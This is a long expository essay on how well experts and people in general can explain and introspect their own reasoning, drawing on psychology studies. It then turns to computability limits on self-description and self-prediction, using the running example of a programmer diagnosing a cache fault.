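The question works better because she can answer it without examining her own rule directly. She can imagine a slightly different log, see what she would conclude from it, and work out which differences matter, so she learns about her skill largely by using it. An expert who recognizes a pattern without knowing why could do the same, as long as someone suggests changes to the right features. The answer tells the newcomer what she responds to in general, but it may not tell him what she was thinking that morning.

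Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, tested whether learners benefit from the recovered steps. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the same neck operation, asking about its goal and equipment, when a surgeon should and shouldn't perform it, every action and decision, and the conditions for choosing each alternative. Each surgeon corrected the write-up of their own interview, and then all six reviewed a combined version. The researchers turned this into a checklist that included details a practised surgeon might forget to mention, such as steadying the windpipe with the weaker hand and testing the tube's inflatable cuff before starting.

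They then randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to two kinds of lesson. Fourteen had the usual lecture, demonstration and guided practice. The other twelve had a lesson in the same format, but its slides and script were based on the interviews, and they had a printed aid to use while they practised. Afterwards everyone performed the operation on a model while surgeons who didn't know which lesson each person had attended scored them out of 19.

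Those taught from the interviews scored 17.75 on average, and the others scored 15.14. The difference is slightly larger than the typical spread of scores within each group and is unlikely to be due to chance. The first group also rated its confidence higher, at 126 out of 140 compared with 111, but it did not do significantly better on a written test of the actions and decisions. The trial is therefore better evidence that the lesson helped people carry out the operation than that it helped them understand it.

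The result probably overstates the benefit. The researchers scored the learners on a checklist that came from the same interviews as the new lesson, so the group that took that lesson had in effect studied the marking scheme. Each group also had its own teacher, and only one of the two had taken part in the interviews. Campbell and colleagues matched the teachers for experience and teaching evaluations, but they couldn't rule out that one was better at teaching this operation. They tested the learners straight after the lesson and on a model, and call for studies of longer-term performance and of patients.

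Interviews like these take time, and researchers usually question several experts because each one remembers different steps. A hospital can justify that for an emergency operation it will teach for years, but the programmer's team won't do it for every fault. A colleague can still use the most useful part of the method by asking her what would have changed her mind, which takes a minute.

### Thinking one can explain

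The programmer may not see any need for such questions. People often believe that they could explain something in full until they try.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. The researchers first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account in which each step caused the next, answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

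People overestimated their understanding of how things work more than their knowledge of facts like national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures like cooking pasta. One likely reason is that they confuse using a thing with understanding it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves. A person who rates her understanding of a zipper may likewise be thinking of how easily she does up a coat. The programmer clears caches every week, so she may feel she understands them thoroughly.

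*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three studies in which people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood other things. After explaining a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. This casts some doubt on the usual explanation for the drop in ratings, that people discover gaps in their knowledge as they write, because writing about zippers can't have shown them a gap in their knowledge of snow. Perhaps the attempt reminded them how much a full explanation requires, or made them more modest in general. If so, a drop in someone's rating doesn't measure how large her gap on that topic was.

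Experts are subject to the illusion even in their own field. *The Curse of Expertise: When More Knowledge Leads to Miscalibrated Explanatory Insight* (Fisher and Keil, 2016) reports that expertise made people more confident that they could explain things, but when they tried to give full explanations, their own limits surprised them.

In Fisher and Keil's first experiment, people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain topics they knew through familiarity but hadn't formally studied. In the second, educated people overestimated how well they could explain topics related to their college major. Fisher and Keil concluded from a third experiment that people overestimated themselves because they didn't recognize how much detailed information they had forgotten.

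A biology graduate may remember that she once understood photosynthesis well, and rate herself by that past understanding. She has no such memory of a topic she never studied, so she can't make the same mistake there. This would explain why education was associated with accurate ratings in the first experiment and with overconfidence in the second.

People with a degree in a subject are experts only in a loose sense, and many may not have used what they studied since graduating. A surgeon who operates every week has less opportunity to forget, but she could still lose knowledge that her daily work doesn't require. The programmer may once have learned how a full cache chooses which copies to discard, but she has never needed to know this to restart one. If the newcomer asks about it, she may start answering confidently and stop after one sentence.

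Experts don't overrate themselves in every respect. A 2025 meta-analysis by Hu and colleagues found that able learners were worse than others at judging how well they had just learned something, and that they erred toward underconfidence. But those learners were judging new knowledge, while the graduates in Fisher and Keil's study were judging knowledge they had acquired long before and had good reason to think they still had.

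Forgotten details and rules that practice has made automatic need different remedies. The programmer still uses her rule about fast replies, so a colleague can uncover it by changing the log and asking what she would do. But if she has forgotten how a cache discards old copies, she will have to look it up, because no question will bring it back.

Neither of these is a mistake about the listener. Tullis and Feder cite studies in which teachers of many subjects and age groups overestimated what their students knew, an error researchers establish by testing the students. Fisher and Keil's participants rated their own ability to explain, then learned how accurate their ratings were by trying to explain. The bias weight, w, doesn't apply to them because they weren't estimating anyone else's judgment. An accurate summary of the listener's knowledge, which helped the helpdesk experts, would not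 have helped them.

Before she meets the newcomer, the programmer can check what she can explain by writing out every step from the log to the cache. Wherever she gets stuck, she can consult a manual or ask a colleague to question her. She still won't know whether the newcomer can follow her explanation.

The curse of knowledge can also keep an expert from discovering a gap in what she can explain. If she thinks a newcomer needs only six words of explanation, she will stop before she reaches the gap, and she can believe for years that she could have told him the rest.

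## How far people can report their own reasoning

Experts who get stuck while explaining a skill at least discover that their explanation is missing something, but people explaining a judgment or a choice seldom get stuck. If the newcomer asks the programmer why she blamed the cache and not the database, she may answer at once that two replies were too fast, and neither of them will see any reason to doubt it. Whether she is right depends on whether she observed her own reasoning or worked out what would make a sensible programmer suspect a cache.

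### Reasons that anyone could have given

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people cannot observe how they reach their judgments and choices, so they explain them using beliefs about what usually leads to what. People share most of these beliefs with others in their culture. On this view, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties. He may have used private information only to check that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

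In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident while trying to influence shoppers with smells. They suspected that people were following a shopper's habit of passing over the first items in case a later one was better.

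In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, learning a related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nearly all could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason.

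Besides overlooking real causes, as the shoppers and students did, people accept false ones. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When someone was stuck, Maier set a cord in motion as if by accident, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that this hint had helped. Maier had also shown some of them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of these people credited it and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

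One participant, a psychology professor, said the solution had come to him with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he may have had this image and that it may even have helped. Their claim is about how one thought leads to the next. The professor could report the image but not what had brought it to mind.

### The comparison with observers

If people can inspect their own reasoning, they should be able to describe it better than an outsider who only guesses. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. They varied whether the reader expected to meet the applicant and whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident.

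Each reader judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much the details had affected each judgment. Observers, who never saw the file, only said how each detail would affect their judgment of someone. For example, they might say how much learning that a woman was attractive would change their liking for her.

| Judgment | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and real effects |
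|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated with the real effects at 0.98. On the other three judgments, readers and observers made similar mistakes.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This standard requires privileged access, the ability to know something about oneself better than an outsider could work it out from the same external evidence. The readers' reports about intelligence were correct, but they may not have been grounded, meaning caused by the states they described. Readers already knew that an excellent academic record suggests intelligence, so they could have given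 the right answer without looking inward. Researchers now apply Nisbett and Wilson's standard to language models.

Experts may describe their reasoning accurately without having observed it. Nisbett and Wilson expect car mechanics to describe fairly accurately how they tell an ignition fault from a carburettor fault, because someone taught them the rules. Similarly, if a programmer's training manual says to check response times, her statement that she checked them may be true, but she could be recalling the manual rather than her own reasoning.

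### What these experiments leave open

The shoppers may have had no chance to notice the effect of position that the interviewers asked about. Someone who compares stockings from left to right and settles on the last pair never needs to think, "This one is on the right." If she says the knit looked finer, she may be accurately reporting her thought. To learn that position also mattered, she would have to know which pair she would have chosen in a different order, and she can't find that out by introspection.

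Nisbett and Wilson concede that the influences they studied may have been only part of the cause, so participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of an item's position to avoid looking silly. The overall error rate means little, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect.

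*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test of whether participants have access to their own reasoning. The two can agree because they rely on the same theory, or because the participant observed the reasoning and the observer guessed well. For example, someone who looks out of a window in Bergen in November and someone who only knows the local climate may both say that it is raining.

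The shared mistakes are more telling than the shared successes, because readers who examined their own reasoning would be unlikely to make the same errors as the observers. But the experiment could measure real effects only for groups. Each reader saw one version of the file, so the results can't show how the spilled coffee affected any particular reader. If it made some like the applicant more and others less, they could all have reported their reactions correctly and the average could still have shown no effect. Each correlation also rests on only five details. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the experiment in 1978 and found evidence that the readers did have access to their reasoning. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

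These experiments still show that something can influence people without their suspecting it, and that a quick, sensible explanation is poor evidence that people know what influenced them, but they don't show that people are usually wrong about the considerations they had in mind.

### Defending a choice one did not make

A shopper who took the right-hand stockings might have chosen that pair wherever it lay, so the experiment couldn't prove her explanation false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen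 it.

People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 cases (13 percent), or at most 26 percent counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces were less alike. Some justified their choice with a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so that feature can't have been their reason. Explanations given after a switch seemed just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others to raters who didn't know which were which.

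The researchers named this effect choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say had become famous without producing a research programme.

The explanation about dark hair is a clear case of confabulation. It doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are confabulated as well, even though the two sound alike. False memories can also sound like true ones, and that doesn't mean all memories are false. Some people who received the wrong photograph had kept at least part of their original reason. They described the face they had really chosen, praising a smile, for example, when the woman in the photograph they were given looked solemn.

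Choosing between strangers' faces also matters little to most people, and *The right face at the wrong place* (2023) cites evidence that the strength of a preference affects how often people notice a switch. In a 2010 study by the same group, though, people tasted or smelled two products and then explained their choice while sampling the product they had rejected. They noticed no more than half of the switches, even between tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

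People may notice the switch but be too polite or puzzled to say so. The lead researcher, Petter Johansson, told the British Psychological Society that interviews with the participants afterwards had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people in total and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not the person mentioned it. Participants also later identified some switches that they had not mentioned at the time.

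The study gives good reason to think that people notice more than 13 percent of switches. Grassi and colleagues call it conclusive evidence that people notice switches and keep quiet, but a widening pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously noticed anything. Participants also picked out the switched pictures only after the researchers had told them about the manipulation, when hindsight could have turned a vague unease into a memory of having noticed.

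People also notice more if someone helps them recall how they chose. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but had an expert interviewer guide participants in describing some of their choices. With this help, participants detected the switch in 80 percent of cases, compared with the usual rate of about 20 percent. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are normally unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

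A simpler explanation is that the interview fixed the chosen face in memory, or made people more alert to something odd. Either would help someone notice a different photograph without showing her what had caused her choice. Still, the result shows that a poor first answer doesn't prove that the person has nothing better to report. *On the possibility and reality of introspection* (Bitbol and Petitmengin, 2013) objects that critics take first-person reports at face value, as if they were exhaustive descriptions of the underlying process. If the newcomer asks the programmer follow-up questions about his first answer, he may get a better one.

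### Thinking aloud

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 with a theory of when verbal reports are accurate. They argued that people can voice the thoughts they are attending to without changing them, as long as nobody asks them to do anything more. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in her head might say, "Sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two." She would have had these thoughts anyway. If she thinks partly in pictures, putting them into words will take her longer, but she should still reach her answer through the same steps.

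Suppose a person doing a calculation splits 17 into ten and seven. If someone asks her why, she has to retrieve a reason from memory or make one up, because the calculation didn't require one. This can interrupt her work and change how she continues. Ericsson and Simon therefore distinguished thinking aloud from explaining.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this distinction in 2011 by combining 94 studies, which had nearly 3,500 participants in total. Each study compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did, with a correlation of −0.03. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent group. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

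When explaining improves a learner's performance, it also makes it harder to tell how she normally thinks. If the programmer explains every step as she reads a log, she may read it more carefully than she would alone. Her explanation could then accurately describe that reading but mislead us about how she usually reads logs.

The meta-analysis shows that thinking aloud has little effect on performance, but it can't show that people mention everything that affects them. A shopper thinking aloud while choosing among the stockings would probably mention the knit and the weave. Her report of her thoughts would be accurate, but it would leave out the influence of position that Nisbett and Wilson found. People using a practised skill have even less to report, because they no longer have the intermediate thoughts.

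The two positions are therefore closer than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson asked people for causes after the event, which is the kind of question Ericsson and Simon distrust. Nisbett and Wilson also said that their experiments couldn't show that people would fail if they were interrupted during a process or told beforehand to pay attention. Ericsson and Simon don't need to claim that the woman doing the sum can say how she knew that six sevens are 42.

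People report their thoughts less accurately if they wait until a task is over. Edward Russo, Eric Johnson and Debra Stephens found in 1989 that people who reported afterwards forgot or fabricated a substantial amount in every task in the study. They recommended testing the validity of each kind of report by experiment instead of assuming it from theory.

### When describing something does harm

Describing what one has seen can also make it harder to recognize, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Those who described him were later worse at picking him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task.

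A large group of laboratories repeated the experiment in a joint project published in 2014 and confirmed the effect, but found that it depended strongly on timing. The effect was small when people wrote the description right after the video and then waited before seeing the line-up, and considerably larger when they waited first and wrote it shortly before the line-up.

One explanation is that people start to rely on their description, which contains less than their memory of the face. Another is that writing about a nose and a chin puts them in the habit of looking at separate features, although they recognize faces better as wholes. The joint project's results fit the second explanation somewhat better, since a habit of looking could wear off during a wait but a poor description would not improve.

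The effect does not necessarily contradict the finding that thinking aloud does no harm, because the two kinds of task differ. Ericsson (2002) points out that the procedures he and Simon recommend encourage people to express their thoughts freely. A witness describing a face, by contrast, has to put into words something she may have remembered without any.

Giving reasons can also change a choice. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler argued in 1991 that it can lead people to look for the option they can best defend instead of the best one. If the programmer knew she would have to justify her diagnosis to a manager, she might pass over a correct hunch about the cache for a theory about the database that is easier to support from the log.

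### Checking reports against a hundred choices

To test people's explanations properly, researchers need a separate measure of how each person decides. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, obtained one by having each participant make a hundred choices between pairs of rental homes, described in a table by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another study, people chose between real films and later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

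Given enough of a person's choices between homes, a computer model can estimate how much each feature matters to her. Suppose size has an importance of 0.6 for her and the kitchen 0.3. A home that scores 1 for size and 0 for its kitchen is worth 0.6 to her. One that scores 0.4 for size and 1 for its kitchen is worth 0.24 plus 0.3, or 0.54, so she should pick the first. In practice, researchers start with her choices and use the model to find the importance numbers that best account for them. They also test whether a shortcut, such as deciding by one feature alone, explains her choices better.

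Afterwards, participants said how much each feature had mattered and which of three shortcuts they had used. Morris and colleagues then recruited observers, who saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out the same things. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

| | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between the model's estimates and people's own reports | 0.80 | 0.57 |
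| Average correlation between the model's estimates and observers' reports | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| People who identified their whole method correctly | 35% | 47% |

A second study with homes gave an even higher correlation, 0.86, for people's own reports. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations remained high when these people were excluded, at 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the features, though they still identified their whole method two or three times as often as they would have by guessing.

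These results contradict the claim that people know no more about their reasons than an observer does, at least for this kind of choice. They also surprised specialists. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The senior faculty among them were furthest off, predicting 0.32.

The task made insight easier than it often is, because every relevant feature was named in a table and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The experiment didn't test whether people could detect an influence like the position of the stockings. A person could weigh size and traffic exactly as she reported and still favour whichever home came second. The older and newer results are compatible if people know what they deliberately weigh but miss influences that never enter their deliberation.

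The participants may have outperformed observers by relying on memories of earlier choices or on beliefs about themselves, such as "I hate small homes," rather than on introspection. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though their evidence doesn't rule it out. People with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate about themselves, and observers weren't more accurate when they resembled the person they were judging in traits such as age and background.

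People's accuracy in reporting their own reasoning ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Those who described themselves as introspective were no more accurate than others, and no other trait the researchers measured was a reliable predictor of accuracy. The newcomer therefore can't rely on the programmer's belief that she understands her own thinking.

### Inner access or self-interpretation

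Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people correctly report their judgments and decisions. *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (Peters, 2013) describes the common assumption that people know other minds by interpreting behaviour, but know their own by introspection, without interpreting themselves. On this view, when the programmer judges that the cache is at fault, something in her mind registers the judgment directly and lets her report it.

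Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, rejects this for judgments, decisions and other attitudes. He argues that people understand themselves with the same ability they use to understand others. They can introspect what they see, hear or imagine, including the words they say silently to themselves, but they have to interpret this evidence to know what they think. The programmer might hear "it's the cache" in her head and infer that she has judged the cache to be the cause. She makes this interpretation so quickly that she experiences it as direct knowledge.

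According to the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), his theory holds that self-knowledge is similar in kind to knowledge of others but can use extra evidence, such as inner speech and mental images. It therefore differs from the view that people know themselves no better than bystanders do. A colleague watching the programmer sees where she scrolls, but the programmer also hears what she says to herself, so her interpretation will often be better than his.

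If self-interpretation is right, misleading evidence should cause the same sort of mistake about oneself as about somebody else. Choice blindness fits this prediction well. A person holding a photograph that she supposedly chose has good evidence that she liked that face, and she interprets herself accordingly. Defenders of inner access can answer that the participant had to rely on memory because the choice was already over. They can also say that people normally have direct access and resort to interpretation only when that access fails. This second reply protects the inner-access theory but makes it harder to test, because almost any mistake then counts as a case where direct access failed.

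Morris and colleagues found that participants could report the reasons for their choices better than observers could, as we would expect if people had inner access to their reasoning. But this doesn't count against Carruthers, because participants may have said things to themselves while choosing, such as "too much traffic", which the observers couldn't hear. A better test would have people repeat a meaningless syllable aloud while they choose, which makes inner speech difficult. If they could still report their reasons much better than observers, Carruthers would have to explain their advantage in some other way, perhaps by images or feelings.

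The theories also make different predictions about people who have trouble understanding others. Carruthers's theory predicts that they will have similar trouble recognizing their own judgments and decisions, because it holds that both tasks depend on one ability. If people know their own thoughts through a separate ability, some should be good at understanding themselves but poor at understanding others, or the reverse. Researchers have looked for such cases among people with autism or schizophrenia but disagree about what they have found.

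### When to believe a report

On either theory, the newcomer can trust the programmer's explanation most if he asks while she is working or immediately afterwards, when she still has her thoughts in mind. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget the details and fill the gaps with what is typical. By Friday, the programmer may describe Monday's caching fault the way anyone would describe one.

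How accurately she can answer also depends on what he asks about. She can probably say what she looked at, which possibilities she considered and which facts she deliberately weighed. She is less likely to know whether the order of the lines affected her, or whether an earlier log made these replies seem faster than they were. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to overlook the effect of things that didn't happen. For example, the log may have had none of the error messages that a failing database produces, and their absence may have led her towards the cache. To find out, he will have to ask about the missing messages, and even then she may agree only because the idea sounds plausible.

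Her confidence won't help him much, since people defending a face they had rejected sounded as sure as people defending a real choice. He can learn more by asking "What went through your mind when you saw those two lines?" than "Why did you blame the cache?" The first question prompts her to recall her thoughts, while the second prompts her to supply a cause. If she says she never thought of the database, he has fairly good reason to believe her. If she says she would have blamed the cache even without the fast replies, she is predicting her own behaviour, and he would do better to show her a log without those replies.

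## Whether a system can in principle explain itself

The newcomer can get better answers from the programmer by asking sooner and more skillfully, but the answers will still be incomplete. Perhaps this is only because of how human brains work, and a machine with a different design could explain itself fully. Or perhaps no system can, for reasons of logic or physics. Some economists, logicians and physicists have argued this, though they mean different things by "explain".

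Suppose the team writes a program that reads the log and flags the faulty component. The program could describe every detail that determines what it does. It could predict which component it will flag before it does so. Or it could give a shorter account that a listener can use, such as why it flagged the cache this morning. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. A program that prints all of its own code has described itself completely, but the newcomer may learn nothing from the ten thousand lines.

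### Hayek's argument from complexity

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations. He held that explaining something means modeling it with classes the mind already has. He also held that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects, and concluded that a mind can explain only what is simpler than itself.

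Hayek supports this by counting. If objects can have or lack each of n features, an apparatus that responds differently to every combination of features needs 2ⁿ responses. With 20 features, it needs more than a million responses, though a single object has at most 20 features. His simplest illustration is a machine that sorts objects by length, which must be able to respond to many lengths even though each object has only one.

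Hayek thought that people could still have an "explanation of the principle", which shows how things of a certain kind work without predicting exactly what one of them will do. Most people, for example, know how clockwork can turn a pair of hands at a steady speed, but not where the hands of a particular clock will be. Such an explanation can still be useful. Marsh (2010) writes in *Hayek* that Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network, valued the book as a suggestion of what to investigate, not as a finished theory.

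The counting argument is flawed because Hayek measures an object by the number of classes it belongs to, but an apparatus by the number of classes it can tell apart. An apparatus with 20 detectors can give more than a million responses, but its design is only a list of the detectors and the wiring between them. Explaining the apparatus requires representing its design, not each response, and the argument doesn't show that a second apparatus of the same size couldn't hold that design.

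Hayek's other illustration has the same weakness. A calculator that shows numbers up to 999,999,999 can't display the number of additions it can perform, since 500 million pairs of different numbers add up to the highest figure alone. But the total is about 250 quadrillion, an eighteen-digit number, and someone could work it out in pieces on the same calculator and write the pieces down.

Hayek allowed that people might build a machine that reproduces the brain's action and predicts what the brain will do. They would understand only the principle of the machine, just as people who build calculators don't know the answers in advance. His limit then applies only to what a brain can do unaided, and it is hard to see why a brain explaining itself has to work without the paper and machines it can use to explain the weather.

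Hayek also argued that nobody can fully explain one mental process in purely physical terms without explaining the whole mind, because each process gets its character from its relations to all the others. The newcomer isn't asking for a physical explanation. "Two replies were too fast" is an explanation in mental and everyday terms, and Hayek accepted that people can understand and partly predict one another in such terms.

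Some very short computer programs completely describe themselves. So although Hayek ultimately called the idea of a mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction", complete self-description is not contradictory.

### A program that prints itself

MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 11* starts from an intuition close to Hayek's. A factory that makes cars must be more complex than a car, because it needs the plans for the car as well as robots and tools. By the same reasoning, a factory that makes copies of itself would have to be more complex than itself. Yet living things reproduce, so something is wrong with the reasoning. One can see what by following this instruction:

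> Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The result is the instruction, including its quotation marks. The phrase in quotation marks contains only half of the instruction, and printing it a second time supplies the other half. The instruction uses the same words once as an order to carry out and once as text to copy.

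The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* gives a version in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked by %r. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is the same two lines.

A program can use its own text in any computation, not just print it. This follows from Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) dates to 1938. Let T be any program that takes an input and the text of a program. Then there is a program R that does to each input what T would do given that input and R's own text.

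R consists of three pieces of code, called A, B and T. A writes out the text of B and T. B reads this output and computes A's text from it, since A is the program that writes exactly that output. B then puts A's text in front, so that memory holds the text of all three pieces when T begins. A stores B's text, but B computes A's text instead of storing it, so neither piece has to contain a copy of itself.

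In an example from the University of Toronto, a program calculates factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It obtains its own code, runs that code on the next smaller number, and multiplies the result by the original number. The team's diagnostic program could obtain its code in the same way and count its rules, or find the rule that mentions response times.

These programs refute Hayek's premise as a claim about complete self-description, because each contains a full description of something exactly as complex as itself. But the theorem only shows that such programs exist. It doesn't show how a brain, or a program without this design, could discover a full description of itself.

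Lawrence University's *A machine that prints its own description* calls the technique "introspection". This is looser than philosophers' use of the word, because the program's text is the same whether the program is halfway through a log or hasn't opened it. The text alone doesn't show what the program is currently doing.

### Why a complete running record leads to a regress

Hayek also argued that a mind cannot completely explain its own present state. If science explained in detail how our picture of the world represents the world, that explanation would become part of the picture. A complete explanation would then have to include an explanation of that explanation, then an explanation of that one, and so on without end.

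A program that keeps a record of its own memory has this problem. Suppose the diagnostic program has 1,000 bits of memory, each 0 or 1, and keeps an exact, up-to-date record of all of them. If the record takes up all 1,000 bits, the program has no room to read a log. If the record takes up only 100 bits, those bits must describe all 1,000, including themselves.

The self-printing program gets around this with a clever code, but no code can do so in general. A 100-bit record can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, while the whole memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so many states must share one record, and nobody can tell from the record which of them the program is in. A short record can still be exact in special cases, for example if every bit outside it happens to be 0.

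The record is also out of date by the time the program finishes writing it, because writing it changes the program's memory. A system can avoid the whole problem by leaving the record out of what it records, recording only earlier states, or storing the record somewhere else.

The team may be able to examine a finished run even if the program didn't record its states. If the program is deterministic, meaning the same code and input always lead to the same steps, the team can keep its code and Monday's log, then replay Monday's run and stop at any step. The programmer can't replay her own thinking this way, because if she rereads Monday's log on Friday, she already knows the answer.

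### Predicting one's own next act

Suppose the team also writes a predictor. It takes the code of any program together with a log, and always says correctly whether the program will blame the cache or the database. The recursion theorem then lets a contrary colleague write a program that does the following:

1. Obtain its own code.
2. Run the predictor on that code and the log.
3. Blame whichever component the predictor did not name.

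Suppose a program reads a prediction of whether it will blame the cache or the database, then blames the other one. The prediction is always wrong, so no predictor can be right about every program. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, uses this kind of proof, called a diagonal argument, to show that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will accept a given input. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) applies the argument to agents who react to predictions about themselves, and concludes that no general algorithm for predicting agents is possible.

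The scientist Donald MacKay made a similar argument about people. As *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) summarizes it, a woman who believes a prediction about what she will do can make it false by doing something else. The logician Kurt Gödel saw the same difficulty. According to notes quoted in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, he thought a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that "no mischievous person will learn it".

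The argument has two premises that often fail in practice. One is that the prediction reaches the system before it acts. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that Alice could predict what Bob will do and put the prediction in a sealed envelope for him to open afterwards, so that he has no chance to defy it. The diagonal argument therefore shows only that a system can't always have a correct prediction of its behaviour before it acts, not that its behaviour is unpredictable.

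The other premise is that the system tends to contradict the prediction, which most systems don't. The programmer says, "I'm going to restart the cache," and then restarts it. She reliably predicts such acts because she has decided to do what she says. A program that always did what it had announced would never be wrong about its next act.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) applies the argument to a physical device with a deadline. A predictor must say which bit an experiment will record, and a controller then adjusts the experiment so that it records the other one. The experiment can involve quantum effects, but the paper attributes the predictor's failure to self-reference, not to quantum randomness.

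Even a cooperative system may be unable to predict itself early enough for the prediction to be useful. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* mentions a computer science theorem suggesting that predicting an agent's choices might take as much computation as the agent uses to make them. If the diagnostic program can find out which cause it will identify only by running the full diagnosis, it will finish the diagnosis before it can predict the result.

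These limits don't apply to accounts of past events. The contrary program can make a prediction false because it hasn't acted yet. Once the programmer has restarted the cache, her explanation can't change what she did.

### What Rice's and Gödel's theorems rule out

Some questions concern everything a program might do, such as whether any log would lead it to attribute a failure to the database. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

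For any program P, one can write a new program that ignores its log, runs P, and reports a database fault if P ever finishes. A procedure that could determine whether the new program ever reports a database fault could also determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. *Physical unknowables* applies this result to physical systems, including ordinary computers. Each step can follow from the previous one by a computable rule, even though no general method can predict the system's long-run behavior.

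The diagnostic program therefore can't contain a general tool that reads any program's code, including its own, and settles every question about what it would do. But Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure for all programs, and engineers can still prove many things about a particular one. The theorem also concerns behaviour on every possible input, whereas the question of why the program blamed the cache this morning concerns only one run. In that run the program read one log, took a finite number of steps and stopped, so anyone with a record of the steps can check them one by one.

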